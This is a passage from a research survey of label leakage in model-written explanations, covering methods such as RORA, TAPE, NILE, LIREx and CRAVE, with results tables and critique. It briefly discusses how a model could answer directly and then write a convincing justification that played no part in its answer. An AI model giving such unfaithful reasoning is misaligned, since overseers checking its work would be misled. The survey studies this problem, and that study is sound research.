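StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation for that question lists the facts that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. Jiang and colleagues scored these lists, the same lists with the answer added, the answer alone, vacuous sentences, and explanations from four language models. People rated only the model-written explanations, on a scale from −1 (does not support the answer) to 3 (adds sufficient information beyond the question and answer).

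| Explanation | RORA | Without the correction | REV | LAS | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 | |
| Human, with the answer added | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | undefined | |
| Vacuous sentence | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 | |
| Bare answer | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | undefined | |
| GPT-4 | 0.283 | 0.501 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | 0.412 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 2.32 |
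| Llama 2 7B | 0.100 | 0.155 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.061 | 0.102 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.39 |

Without the correction, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the human explanation, and adding a good explanation to the answer does not raise its score. With the correction, the bare answer scores close to zero, and adding the answer to the human explanation hardly changes the explanation's score. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation in those rows leaks the label.

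The absolute scores show that T5-base was a weak evaluator. With two possible answers, guessing has an uncertainty of 0.693 in natural logarithms. The bare answer scored 0.673. If it removed all of the evaluator's uncertainty, T5-base typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 51% from the question alone. By the same calculation, a RORA score of 0.115 corresponds to about 57%, and GPT-4's 0.283 to about 68%. When DeBERTa, a stronger classifier, replaced T5-base, the score for human explanations rose to 0.381, while the bare answer scored 0.024.

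The correction lowers the score of the human explanations by only 5%, but lowers the scores of the four models' explanations by 35% to 44%. All four models had the answer in their prompts. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that it could not explain the answer because it was "not accurate". The human explanations are lists of facts with no stated conclusion, so they contain fewer words for the correction to discount.

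RORA and the uncorrected score both rank the four models in the same order as the human raters, so this result doesn't show that the correction is needed. LAS puts GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, and REV almost reverses the human order. On individual explanations, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV, but RORA still leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The raters were also told to discount text that only restated the question and answer, which favors RORA because it is designed to do the same.

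### What a small model can miss

Jiang and colleagues used a small model to find words that reveal the label because they expected it to learn shortcuts but not reasoning. On StrategyQA they used fastText, which treats a text roughly as a bag of words. It can easily detect "The answer is True". It can also detect the negations in vacuous sentences, which explains why the score for those sentences falls from 0.505 to 0.043.

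RORA is less suited to ECQA, where the explanations always discuss the correct option first. It gives ECQA explanations a score of 1.30, far above the 0.398 for CoS-E, and adding the answer raises it only to 1.33. The ECQA score is very high, given that complete uncertainty among five options is 1.61. But RORA's detector gives each word one average value for the whole dataset, so it cannot flag a word for its position. Some of the 1.30 is therefore probably leakage. Shuffling the sentences before scoring them would indicate how much.

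The threshold for flagging words also matters. With DeBERTa as the evaluator, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the score of vacuous explanations to around zero. The researchers could tell that the lower threshold was better because they had written the leaking explanations themselves, but this check isn't available for ordinary explanations. The penalty weight λ was easier to set. As λ rose from 1 to 20, scores for human explanations with and without the answer converged, but above 100 all the scores fell toward zero.

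A text may still leak its label when a detector finds nothing. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) searched court documents for the names of the labels that models had to predict. On one Dutch task, this search alone classified 96% of documents correctly, against 50% for always choosing the most common label. On another, the search found nothing, yet language models agreed closely with the gold labels (kappas of 0.78 to 0.96). The search cannot show whether the models used subtler cues or the task was easy.

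Even explicit statements of the answer can be hard to detect. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores reasoning by how much it helps another model, and drops measurements where the part shown to that model already contains the answer. Its detectors for these cases reached F1 scores of 0.82 on mathematics, 0.75 on science questions and 0.70 on law-school admission questions.

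Other researchers have language models judge whether an explanation adds information. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists the pieces of information in an explanation that do more than repeat the hypothesis, and the explanation counts as informative if there is at least one. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) has a Qwen model rate how much new knowledge an explanation adds to a claim, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model also rates how misleading the explanation is by comparing it with the true verdict, so an explanation could do well on this rating just by stating the verdict. A language model can recognize a paraphrase that a word-based detector would miss, but neither paper's measure of new information tests whether a classifier benefits from it.

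### Words that reveal the label and give the reason

RORA discounts words that point to the same label whatever the question is. It does not penalize an explanation just because it implies the answer. The facts about horses and people imply that Chuck Norris could ride a horse, but none of the words is likely to appear with the label "true" across the whole dataset.

In some tasks, the words that reveal the label are also part of the reasoning. The e-SNLI explanation about the stick ends with the adult "is not empty-handed". The word "not" helps reveal that the label is contradiction, but it is also central to the explanation. Rewriting the explanation for entailment might remove "not", and the evaluator would then learn to disregard a word that matters to the reasoning. Similarly, "no studies exist" would reveal the verdict "not enough information" on a health claim and would also be the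 correct reason for it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the leaking and informative parts of an explanation are usually hard to separate. They tested their method on StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, where facts about the question matter more than recurring inference words, so their results don't show how well it would work on NLI.

RORA also corrects only for wording. An explainer that knows the answer can leak it through its choice of facts, for example by listing only those that favor "yes". No single word gives the answer away then, so RORA doesn't lower the explanation's score. GPT-4's score of 0.283 may therefore still be partly due to its having seen the gold label.

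### Whether giving away the answer is a defect

Jiang and colleagues argue that a good explanation supports its answer through some mechanism, such as a chain of deductions, and that restating the answer only makes the answer easier to predict. This is convincing for an explanation like "The answer is True", but less so for a complete argument, which should lead the reader to its conclusion.

Some recent work requires a model's reasoning to reveal its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that written reasoning should determine the model's answer and contain everything relevant to it in the prompt. A classifier given only such reasoning would do extremely well. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) prompts OpenAI's o3-mini for reasoning from which a verifier can deduce the same answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly argue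 that an explanation should depend on the label as well as the input, since the same text can have different labels for different tasks.

These arguments concern how well an explanation accounts for an answer, not whether it taught a classifier anything. Reasoning that determines the answer may be what someone checking a model's work needs. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* also requires that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Without this condition, a model could answer directly from the prompt and write a convincing justification that had no effect on the answer.

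Leakage does not necessarily harm human readers either. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer StrategyQA questions before and after reading explanations written by GPT-3 and two T5 models. Only 18% of the explanations turned a wrong answer into a right one. When the researchers analyzed which properties of the explanations went with correct answers afterward, leakage on its own made almost no difference. The pair of properties with the largest positive effect was being grammatical and leaking the answer, but the estimate was 0.226 with a standard deviation of 0.55, so the true effect could easily be zero.

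This result gives only limited support to the claim that leakage does no harm, because a reader who copies a correct answer counts as having been helped. The explanations also leaked GPT-3's own answers, which were correct for only 60% of the questions.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a test in which copying the answer would not be enough. After reading an explanation for one question, people answered related questions, some of which had the opposite answer. For example, one explanation of whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. A reader could also use those figures to decide whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland, but someone who had learned only that the first answer was "yes" could not work it out. Explanations that had corrected people's answers to the original questions also improved their answers to the related ones, while unhelpful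 explanations often made them worse. Comparing leaking and non-leaking explanations on these related questions would better test whether leakage interferes with learning.

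## Explanations from a model that has not seen the answer

A model that was not given the label can still reveal its guess in the explanation, so a classifier's accuracy may rise because of that guess and not any knowledge or reasoning the explanation contains.

### CAGE and commonsense questions

Rajani and colleagues collected the human-written CoS-E explanations for CAGE, an early example of this approach. They trained an early GPT model to imitate these explanations. The model then received questions and their answer options, but not the correct answers, and wrote explanations for BERT to read together with the questions.

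On the version with three options per question, BERT scored 63.8% without explanations and 72.6% with GPT's. This 8.8-point gain is about a third of the 26 points that human explanations added when BERT could read them at test time. On the version with five options, BERT scored 56.7% without explanations and 55.7% with GPT's.

GPT's guesses could account for much of the gain on the easier version. More than half of the human explanations contain the correct answer, so a model that imitates them will tend to name an option too, and GPT's explanations did so 43% of the time. A guess is also less likely to be right on the harder version, which has two more wrong options, whereas a relevant fact should still help. But the other 57% of GPT's explanations named no option, so some of the gain may have come from their content.

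### TAPE and the subjects of research papers

By 2023, language models' guesses were good enough to be useful in themselves. *Harnessing Explanations* (He, Bresson and colleagues, 2023) presents TAPE (title, abstract, prediction and explanation), a system that uses both a language model's guess and its explanation to sort research papers by subject.

The papers form a graph in which each paper is a node and each citation is a link. A graph neural network classifies a paper from its own features and those of the papers linked to it, which helps because papers often cite others in the same field. TAPE works in three steps:

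1. GPT-3.5 reads a paper's title and abstract, lists the most likely categories in order and explains its choices. For computer science papers on arXiv, an online repository, it lists five out of 40 categories.
2. One DeBERTa model learns to predict the category from the title and abstract, and another learns to predict it from the explanation alone. Their internal representations become two sets of features, and GPT-3.5's ranked list becomes a third.
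3. Three graph networks, one for each set of features, predict the category, and TAPE averages their predictions.

The guesses appear openly in the explanations. In the paper's main example, the explanation describes a dataset for recognizing text in images as "a topic related to computer vision (cs.CV)" and then names the other four categories on the list.

He and colleagues tested TAPE on papers from January to September 2023, well after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

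| Classifier | What it receives | Accuracy on 2023 papers |
|---|---|---|
| RevGAT, a graph network | Simple word-based features, citations | 65.63% |
| GPT-3.5 | Title and abstract | 73.56% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Title and abstract | 73.58% |
| TAPE with a network that ignores citations | Title, abstract, predictions, explanations | 83.85% |
| TAPE with RevGAT | The same, plus citations | 84.23% |

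RevGAT without explanations, the matching baseline for the full system, scored 18.6 points lower. But TAPE also replaced RevGAT's simple word-based features with DeBERTa's much richer ones, so the explanations can't account for the whole difference. A fairer comparison is between DeBERTa and the version of TAPE that ignores citations, which scored 10.3 points higher. This gain is also uncertain, because an appendix table gives DeBERTa's accuracy as 78.32%, which would reduce it to 5.5 points.

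Another result in the same appendix is hard to reconcile with simple copying. He and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 13B, which classified only 44.52% of the 2023 papers correctly. TAPE still scored 84.07%, almost the same as before. If it had just copied the explainer's first choice, its score would have fallen by 29 points. Perhaps TAPE relied mostly on the title and abstract. The trained networks may also have learned to correct Llama's errors, for instance where it regularly confuses two categories. TAPE's score with only the title and abstract would help distinguish these possibilities, but He and colleagues tested the sets of features separately only on ogbn-arxiv, an older collection of arXiv papers.

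| Graph network | Title and abstract | Explanation | Bare predictions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.98% | 74.60% | 74.00% | 75.20% |
| GraphSAGE | 74.20% | 75.35% | 75.24% | 76.72% |
| RevGAT | 75.04% | 75.29% | 75.19% | 77.50% |

Using the full explanation instead of the bare list of categories raised the score by at most 0.6 points, and by only 0.1 points with two of the three networks. *When Do LLMs Help With Node Classification?* (2025) describes TAPE as using the language model as a reasoner, but here the model's reasoning added little to its predictions. The DeBERTa model that read only the explanations scored 74.32% before any graph network was involved. GPT-3.5 scored 73.50% by itself, and a classifier that mainly copied its guesses would score about the same.

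Combining all three sets of features raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 points over the title and abstract alone. Some of this gain may come from averaging, since the average of several networks is often more accurate than any one of them. Averaging three networks trained only on the title and abstract would have shown how much of the gain came from averaging.

He and colleagues also offer a proof that explanations can help. Let Z be the small model's representation of a text, Z_L the large model's representation, E the explanation and y the label. They assume that the explanation captures the large model's representation almost completely, so that H(Z_L|E) = ε, and that this representation would reduce the uncertainty about the label by a larger amount ε′. Then

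H(y|Z,E) ≤ H(y|Z,Z_L) + H(Z_L|E) = H(y|Z) − ε′ + ε < H(y|Z)

This does not contradict the earlier result that a label-free explanation adds no Shannon information, because Z is a small model's imperfect summary of the text, not the text itself. However, the first assumption is hard to satisfy. The uncertainty about a label with 40 possible values is at most 5.3 bits, so ε′ cannot be larger than that, and a short explanation would have to determine the large model's representation even more closely. The proof also doesn't separate the large model's knowledge from its guesses, since its representation may contain both.

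### Memorized labels and written verdicts

He et al. use "label leakage" to mean memorized test labels, not a verdict written into the explanation, and they collected the 2023 papers to address it. These papers rule out memorization, but GPT-3.5 can write its verdict into an explanation as easily for a new paper as for an old one.

Memorized labels do not seem to have mattered much for the arXiv papers. In *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts, and Why?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a set of 2023 papers to resemble ogbn-arxiv, whose test papers date from 2019. If ChatGPT had memorized the older labels, its accuracy should drop more on the new papers than the accuracy of a graph network trained from scratch. ChatGPT's accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 73.5%, while that of the graph network GCN dropped from 75.4% to 70.3%. Llama 2 7B lost slightly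 more than GCN in one of two comparisons (6.7 points against 5.1), but Huang and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

Another sign of possible memorization was that ChatGPT's accuracy depended on how the prompt described the categories. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs*, asked it to classify ogbn-arxiv papers. Its accuracy was 48.5% with codes such as "cs.CV", 51.8% with plain names such as "computer vision", and 74.5% when the prompt just asked for an "arxiv cs subcategory", the wording that TAPE uses. This phrase might have helped ChatGPT recall the papers, but it was similarly effective on papers published after ChatGPT's training data ended. These tests cover only arXiv papers, so they can't rule out memorization on the older Cora and PubMed collections that He and colleagues also used.

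A written verdict is harder to judge because the same passage can also contain useful knowledge. In one PubMed example, a network trained on titles and abstracts classified a paper as being about experimentally induced diabetes, while a network trained on explanations correctly chose type 2 diabetes. He and colleagues credit GPT-3.5's knowledge that two strains of mice in the abstract are common models of type 2 diabetes, which a small classifier might lack. But the prompt also told GPT-3.5 to name the type of diabetes and explain its choice, so the second network could have read the answer in the explanation without using the fact about mice.

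### Bare guesses, explanations and definitions

Chen and colleagues examined TAPE's components on PubMed, where the task is to choose among three types of diabetes, and on Cora, a set of machine learning papers in seven categories. They also introduced an alternative, KEA, in which ChatGPT lists the technical terms in a paper and describes each one without classifying the paper. KEA can therefore supply background knowledge without an explicit guess at the category. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses TAPE and KEA as its two representative explanation-based methods.

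The table shows results for a simple neural network that ignores citations, trained on 20 labeled papers per category. The first row gives GPT-3.5's own accuracy, which He and colleagues measured.

| What the classifier receives | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| (GPT-3.5's own answers) | 67.7% | 93.4% |
| Bare predictions | 63.6% | 93.3% |
| Title and abstract | 74.3% | 80.4% |
| Title and abstract, with explanations | 75.7% | 90.3% |
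| Title and abstract, with KEA's descriptions | 76.1% | 80.7% |

On PubMed, where GPT-3.5 was nearly always right, explanations added 9.9 points, while KEA's descriptions, in which ChatGPT supplied knowledge without classifying the paper, added only 0.4. On Cora, where GPT-3.5 was wrong about a third of the time, explanations added 1.5 points and descriptions 1.9. The gain from explanations thus depended heavily on how accurate GPT-3.5's guesses were. The two graph networks that Chen and colleagues tested showed a similar contrast between explanations and descriptions on PubMed. The classifier also did worse with the text and explanations than with the bare predictions, so at this level of training there is no sign that the reasoning added anything beyond GPT-3.5's answer.

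Chen and colleagues give the same reason for the difference between the datasets. When they removed the separate list of predictions, the explanations still contained them. They nevertheless conclude that TAPE's effectiveness comes mainly from its explanations, because predictions alone performed less consistently across datasets. That describes the results fairly, but it doesn't show that the reasoning helped. An explanation contains the prediction and repeats much of the paper being classified, so it can outperform the prediction alone without adding any new knowledge.

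With a larger training set, in which 60% of the Cora papers were labeled, the same simple network scored 70.3% with bare predictions and 80.4% with explanations alone, for example. Copying the guess cannot explain this ten-point difference. But the network scored 78.2% with the title and abstract processed the same way, so most of the difference could come from what the explanations repeat from that text. The scores for explanations alone also need some caution, because for a second method of encoding the text, Chen and colleagues print the same twelve scores for TAPE's explanations as for KEA's descriptions, and one set is probably a copying error.

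Neither study reports the comparison that would best isolate the reasoning, which is between the text with an explanation and the text with only the explainer's guess. Other work suggests that explanations can do more than pass on a guess. On KuaiLive, another classification dataset, *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) found that a language model's prediction alone was less accurate than every specialized baseline. Its method scored 71.1% with placebo explanations, well below its score with real ones. The gain on this dataset therefore cannot come only from the model's prediction or from having more text.

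### From human explanations to generated ones

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 classifier on human e-SNLI explanations, and its accuracy fell when it received model-written ones at test time. On commonsense questions, the same switch can reduce accuracy far more.

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, tested explanations that GPT-2 wrote without seeing the label, using BERT as the classifier on both ECQA and e-SNLI. For ECQA, BERT scored each answer option separately, together with an explanation of why that option was right or wrong, and the highest-scoring option became its answer.

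| Explanations in training | Explanations at test | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8% | 89.8% |
| Human | Human | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Human | GPT-2's | 25.3% | 84.4% |
| Human, then GPT-2's | GPT-2's | 46.0% | 86.6% |

On ECQA, switching from human to generated explanations cut accuracy from 94.5% to 25.3%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Further training on GPT-2's explanations raised it to 46.0%, 12 points more than BERT scored without explanations. On e-SNLI, the drop was smaller, but even the retrained classifier did worse than the one without explanations.

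Kunz and colleagues conclude that the extra training taught BERT to tell reliable from unreliable information. This is plausible, but the gain on ECQA starts from a very weak baseline of 46.0%. BERT scored 56.7% without explanations on the five-option questions in Rajani's study, although the set-ups differ, and judging each option separately may have made the task harder.

The errors in GPT-2's explanations are a likelier cause of the collapse than their unfamiliar writing style. A classifier trained only on GPT-2's explanations scored 40.6% when tested on similar ones and 52.2% on human ones, so it could use human explanations despite never having trained on them.

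More valid reasoning did not make the explanations more useful, either. A second GPT-2 model learned both to predict the label and to write an explanation. The researchers judged the reasoning valid in 10.7% of its ECQA explanations, compared with 28.5% for the first model. Yet after retraining, BERT scored 46.8% with the second model's explanations and 46.0% with the first's. The second model added new information more often, though most of it was wrong, and Kunz and colleagues suggest that even false statements may have given BERT useful context. Alternatively, the two models' explanations may have conveyed about equally good guesses at the label.

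Kunz and colleagues thought their results conflicted with those of CAGE, which they describe as succeeding after training on human explanations and testing on generated ones. But Rajani and colleagues describe CAGE as using generated explanations in both training and testing. If so, its BERT classifier had already learned how much to rely on generated explanations, and the results do not conflict.

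*Beyond Surface Alignment* compares human, generated and random explanations on another task, sorting online posts about opioids into six categories, such as medical use, addiction and recovery. Each explanation is a passage copied from the post to justify its label, so the few label words that the study found in the human explanations came from the post itself. The study's search for these words could not detect whether the choice of passage revealed the label.

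The T5-11B and DeBERTa classifiers were trained with human-selected passages. At test time, they received human-selected passages, passages selected by another T5-11B model that had not seen the label, or random sentences from the post. The first row shows separate classifiers trained and tested without explanations.

| Explanation at test | T5-11B, expert labels | DeBERTa, expert labels | T5-11B, novice labels | DeBERTa, novice labels |
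|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 67.6% | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| Human | 76.6% | 73.8% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Model-selected | 70.3% | 70.3% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Random sentence | 69.6% | 65.8% | 68.3% | 67.9% |

The study emphasizes that model-selected passages did better than random ones, but the comparison with no explanation matters more for practical use. Compared with no explanation, the model-selected passages raised DeBERTa's scores by 2.7 and 4.0 points and lowered T5-11B's by 1.1 and 2.9.

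The explainer's guess could account for this difference. T5-11B is the better classifier without explanations, so passages chosen by a model of the same kind could pass on a better judgment to DeBERTa but add little for another T5-11B. With these passages, the two classifiers also had the same accuracy as each other on each test set, as they might if both followed the same guesses. The evidence is thin, though, because each difference from the classifiers without explanations is only about four to twelve posts.

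## One explanation for every possible label

When a classifier receives a single explanation, it can work out which label the explanation supports and copy that label. Some researchers avoid this by having the explainer argue for every possible label. In NLI, the classifier then receives an argument for each of entailment, neutral and contradiction with every pair of sentences. Since all three are always present, the presence of any one doesn't reveal the answer, and the classifier has to judge which argument fits the pair.

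In this design, the explainer receives every possible label, with no indication of which is correct. The same procedure therefore works on new inputs, unlike one that puts each test item's gold label in the prompt.

### Three generators and a judge

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) applied this design to NLI in response to a system by Camburu and colleagues, in which one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone. The first network must already have inferred the correct label to explain it, so the second may only need to recognize the typical form of explanations for that label.

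NILE uses three copies of GPT-2. Each copy trains on the human e-SNLI explanations for just one label and then writes an explanation for every sentence pair. A RoBERTa classifier uses these explanations to score the three labels. Kumar and Talukdar tried classifiers that score each explanation separately, read all three as one text, or count a bad argument for entailment as evidence for contradiction. For example, the entailment explanation "A dog is a cat" points to contradiction.

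They trained on SNLI and also tested on MNLI, which covers more kinds of speech and writing. The ranges in the table span the results from the different ways of combining the explanations.

| What the classifier receives | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair only | 91.49% | 79.29% |
| Three explanations only | 84.13–88.11% | 54.95–61.33% |
| Pair and explanations | 90.91–91.12% | 74.84–77.07% |
| Pair and explanations, after extra training on mismatched explanations | 90.73–90.91% | 72.91–72.94% |

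Every version with explanations was less accurate than the classifier that read only the pair. Adding explanations to the pair lowered accuracy by less than one point on SNLI and by two to six points on MNLI. However, Kumar and Talukdar mainly wanted explanations that determined the prediction.

A classifier given only the three explanations reached up to 88.11% accuracy on SNLI. Unlike a classifier given only the human e-SNLI explanation, it had to distinguish the right explanation from two others. It may have identified which one was true, since such explanations often restate the relevant parts of both sentences. It may also have relied on which ones were badly written, since the contradiction generator was never trained on pairs with other labels.

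The explanations could have differed more in quality during training than at test time. The paper's description suggests that the generators and the classifier were trained on the same pairs. If so, only the generator for the gold label had been trained on the human explanation of each training pair.

### Removing the explanations and swapping them

Kumar and Talukdar tested in two ways whether the classifier used the content of the explanations. They removed the explanations in one test, and in the other they replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label from another sentence pair. The table gives accuracy on SNLI's development set for two ways of combining the explanations.

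| Training and scoring | Normal input | No explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, separate scores | 91.6% | 33.8% | 88.1% |
| Ordinary training, evidence for and against | 91.6% | 33.8% | 89.6% |
| Extra training, separate scores | 91.3% | 33.8% | 35.3% |
| Extra training, evidence for and against | 91.2% | 33.8% | 31.6% |

The design guarantees the collapse to 33.8%, because only the explanations distinguish the inputs for the three labels. Without them, the classifier has no basis for choosing among the labels, so the collapse doesn't prove that it depended on the explanations. The swap is more informative. After ordinary training, replacing every explanation with one about different people and events lowered accuracy by only two to four points.

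Kumar and Talukdar attribute this to the classifier using each explanation as a question. It could recognize an entailment explanation by its form, ignore its content, and decide from the pair alone whether entailment held. This is a rationale shortcut even though the explanation doesn't reveal the answer.

To address this, they added entailment explanations from other pairs to each pair labeled entailment and trained the classifier to score the pair's own explanation higher. After this extra training, swapping the explanations reduced accuracy to about chance.

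That result is weaker than it looks, because the test repeats the kind of mismatch used in training. A classifier could check that an explanation mentions the same things as the pair and then decide the label from the pair, as before. When none of the three explanations belongs to the pair, it would reject them all and have no basis for choosing. The collapse therefore shows that the classifier checks whether an explanation belongs to the pair, but not that it evaluates the explanation's reasoning. Replacing a sound explanation with a false one about the same pair would be a harder test. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their remedy leaves room for other biases.

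### Explanations that had to support a wrong label

For every pair, two of NILE's three generators have to produce an explanation for a wrong label. Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) argued in *LIREx* that this leads to spurious explanations. For example, if the premise is that a man is playing the drums and the hypothesis is that he is playing a musical instrument, the contradiction generator can output that a man playing the drums is not playing an instrument.

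LIREx keeps the label out of the generator's prompt. One model marks the words in the hypothesis that would matter for each label, and a single GPT-2 uses the pair with those words marked to write three explanations, one per label. An ordinary NLI classifier, the selector, then predicts the label, and the final classifier reads the pair with the explanation for the predicted label.

Zhao and Vydiswaran illustrate the difference with families queuing for an amusement park ride and the hypothesis that people are waiting to see a movie. The correct label is contradiction. The generator wrote that waiting in line "means that they are waiting to see a movie" when its prompt included the entailment label. Without the label, it wrote that people waiting in line are not waiting to see a movie.

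The new explanation is more sensible, but it no longer supports entailment, and all three explanations for this pair now point toward contradiction. Hiding the label has removed the symmetry between the labels, so the explanations can contain the generator's own guess. The selector adds another guess when it chooses which explanation the final classifier receives.

LIREx scored 91.87% on SNLI, against 91.55% for a classifier that read only the pair. The gain of 0.32 points is statistically significant over five runs, but it amounts to only about 31 of 9,824 test pairs. MNLI showed no similar gain, with changes of −0.27 and +0.06 points on its two test sets. The SNLI gain may not come from the explanations, because the final classifier trained on the selector's probabilities instead of the gold labels, and such softer targets can improve a classifier by themselves. Training a classifier on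 those probabilities without explanations would show whether the explanations helped.

A classifier trained on the selected explanation alone reached 90.03% accuracy, which is unsurprising because a model with about 91.5% accuracy selected the explanation. The full classifier relied mostly on the pair. Its accuracy was 91.07% when Zhao and Vydiswaran removed the explanation and 62.21% when they removed the pair.

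Zhao and Vydiswaran also tested replacing the selected explanation with a random one of the three. Accuracy fell from 91.80% to 91.55% with LIREx's explanations and from 91.46% to 85.58% with NILE's. They attribute the larger drop to NILE's spurious explanations. Leakage of the selector's guess would also produce a larger drop with NILE, because a random NILE explanation usually argues for a different label from the selected one, whereas LIREx's three explanations may all support the same label.

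### Arguing that a claim is true and that it is false

Recent fact-checking systems have large language models argue both sides of a claim, and the systems rely on the correct side being argued better. In *CRAVE* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes one argument that a claim is true and one that it is false, both from the same Wikipedia evidence. It then reads both arguments and gives its own verdict. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier makes the final decision.

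The table compares CRAVE to its individual parts on HOVER, whose claims require two to four linked facts, and on FEVEROUS, another set of complex claims. The evidence is either what the system retrieved or the correct evidence supplied with the dataset.

| Claims | Evidence | RoBERTa with evidence, no arguments | Explainer's verdict | CRAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER, two facts | Retrieved | 46.27% | 68.12% | 69.80% |
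| HOVER, three facts | Retrieved | 52.73% | 57.09% | 69.63% |
| HOVER, four facts | Retrieved | 49.18% | 58.42% | 65.83% |
| FEVEROUS | Retrieved | 47.73% | 69.37% | 74.95% |
| HOVER, two facts | Supplied | 70.43% | 73.09% | 77.89% |
| HOVER, three facts | Supplied | 68.09% | 62.65% | 75.90% |
| HOVER, four facts | Supplied | 70.27% | 59.10% | 72.86% |
| FEVEROUS | Supplied | 92.64% | 82.53% | 93.55% |

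CRAVE is more accurate than the explainer's verdict in every row, often by more than ten points, so it can't just be copying that verdict. But for two-fact claims with retrieved evidence, copying would explain nearly all of its accuracy. RoBERTa alone is near chance there, and CRAVE is only 1.7 points more accurate than the verdict.

### An order that carries the verdict

CRAVE has a direct channel for the explainer's verdict. The argument that agrees with the verdict always goes first, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

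p = w₁ · p₁ + w₂ · p₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Here p₁ is the probability of "true" that the classifier assigns after reading the claim with the first argument, and p₂ is the probability it assigns after reading the claim with the second. Suppose w₁ is 0.6 and the classifier ignores the arguments' merits, giving 90% to whichever side an argument takes. If the explainer's verdict is "true", p is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the verdict is "false", p is 0.42. The prediction always follows the verdict, even though every claim comes with an argument for each side.

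Zheng and colleagues intended the order to show the classifier which argument the language model picked as more convincing. Unlike ECQA's sentence order, CRAVE's order reveals only the language model's guess, not the gold label. A gain from this order still would not show that the classifier had compared the arguments.

The closest thing to a test of order is a comparison of two other RoBERTa set-ups, one that orders its inputs by the verdict and one that does not. Ordering by the verdict lowered accuracy on all four groups of claims, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. The version without this ordering scored 72.86% to 93.31%, almost the same as CRAVE. This suggests that order contributes little, but Zheng and colleagues ran the comparison only with supplied evidence, where RoBERTa is usually more accurate than the explainer. The verdict is more useful when the evidence is retrieved.

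### When both arguments take the same side

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, avoid this use of order. Their system, G-Defense, splits a news claim into smaller claims and builds a graph linking those that depend on each other. GPT-3.5 generates arguments for and against each smaller claim using retrieved news reports, and a fine-tuned Flan-T5 model takes the graph and all the arguments as input. The argument for "true" always comes first, so position carries no information about the verdict.

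Replacing each pair of arguments with a single explanation lowered macro F1 from 65.65 to 55.94 on RAWFC, which has three labels, and from 32.09 to 29.46 on LIAR-RAW, which has six. A single explanation can pass on GPT-3.5's guess, but GPT-3.5 is weak at this task and scored only 44.43 on RAWFC when given only the claim. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of opposing arguments, because two explanations also contain more text and probably more facts. RAWFC's test set is also small, with about 200 claims.

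Wang and colleagues assumed that the correct side gets the better argument, and checked this by having GPT-4 rate the arguments from 1 to 5. On true claims, Llama 3.1's arguments for "true" averaged 4.33 for soundness, compared with 3.57 for its arguments for "false". However, GPT-4 may already have had information that many of these claims were true, which could have influenced its ratings.

The prompt told GPT-3.5 not to state the label, yet several arguments begin with phrases such as "The claim is false because". This would be harmless if the two arguments always took opposite sides, but sometimes they agree. When GPT-3.5 had to argue that the purpose of the 22nd Amendment was to stop Franklin D. Roosevelt from being re-elected, it wrote that the amendment was not intended for that, just as it did when arguing for "false". A classifier can therefore find GPT-3.5's verdict by checking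 whether both arguments support the same label. Wang and colleagues regard such lapses as helpful because they can expose the truth. They help when GPT-3.5 is right, but the classifier is then relying on GPT-3.5's verdict instead of comparing two cases.

### Opposing assumptions in safety filters

Safety filters, which screen the prompts people send to a chatbot, now use two-sided arguments too. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write the strongest case that a prompt is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, then compare them and give a label. The untuned model wrote the training examples of this reasoning without seeing the gold labels. The researchers shuffled the order of the two cases and set a fixed length limit for each.

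They trained a filter on each of three datasets and tested each filter on all three. The table shows the average F1 score for unsafe prompts over the three tests on a filter's own training dataset, and separately over the six tests on other datasets. The new training loss gives more weight to the label and less to the long reasoning text.

| Reasoning | Training loss | Same dataset | Other datasets |
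|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| One-sided | Standard | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Two-sided | Standard | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| One-sided | New | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Two-sided | New | 86.0 | 76.8 |

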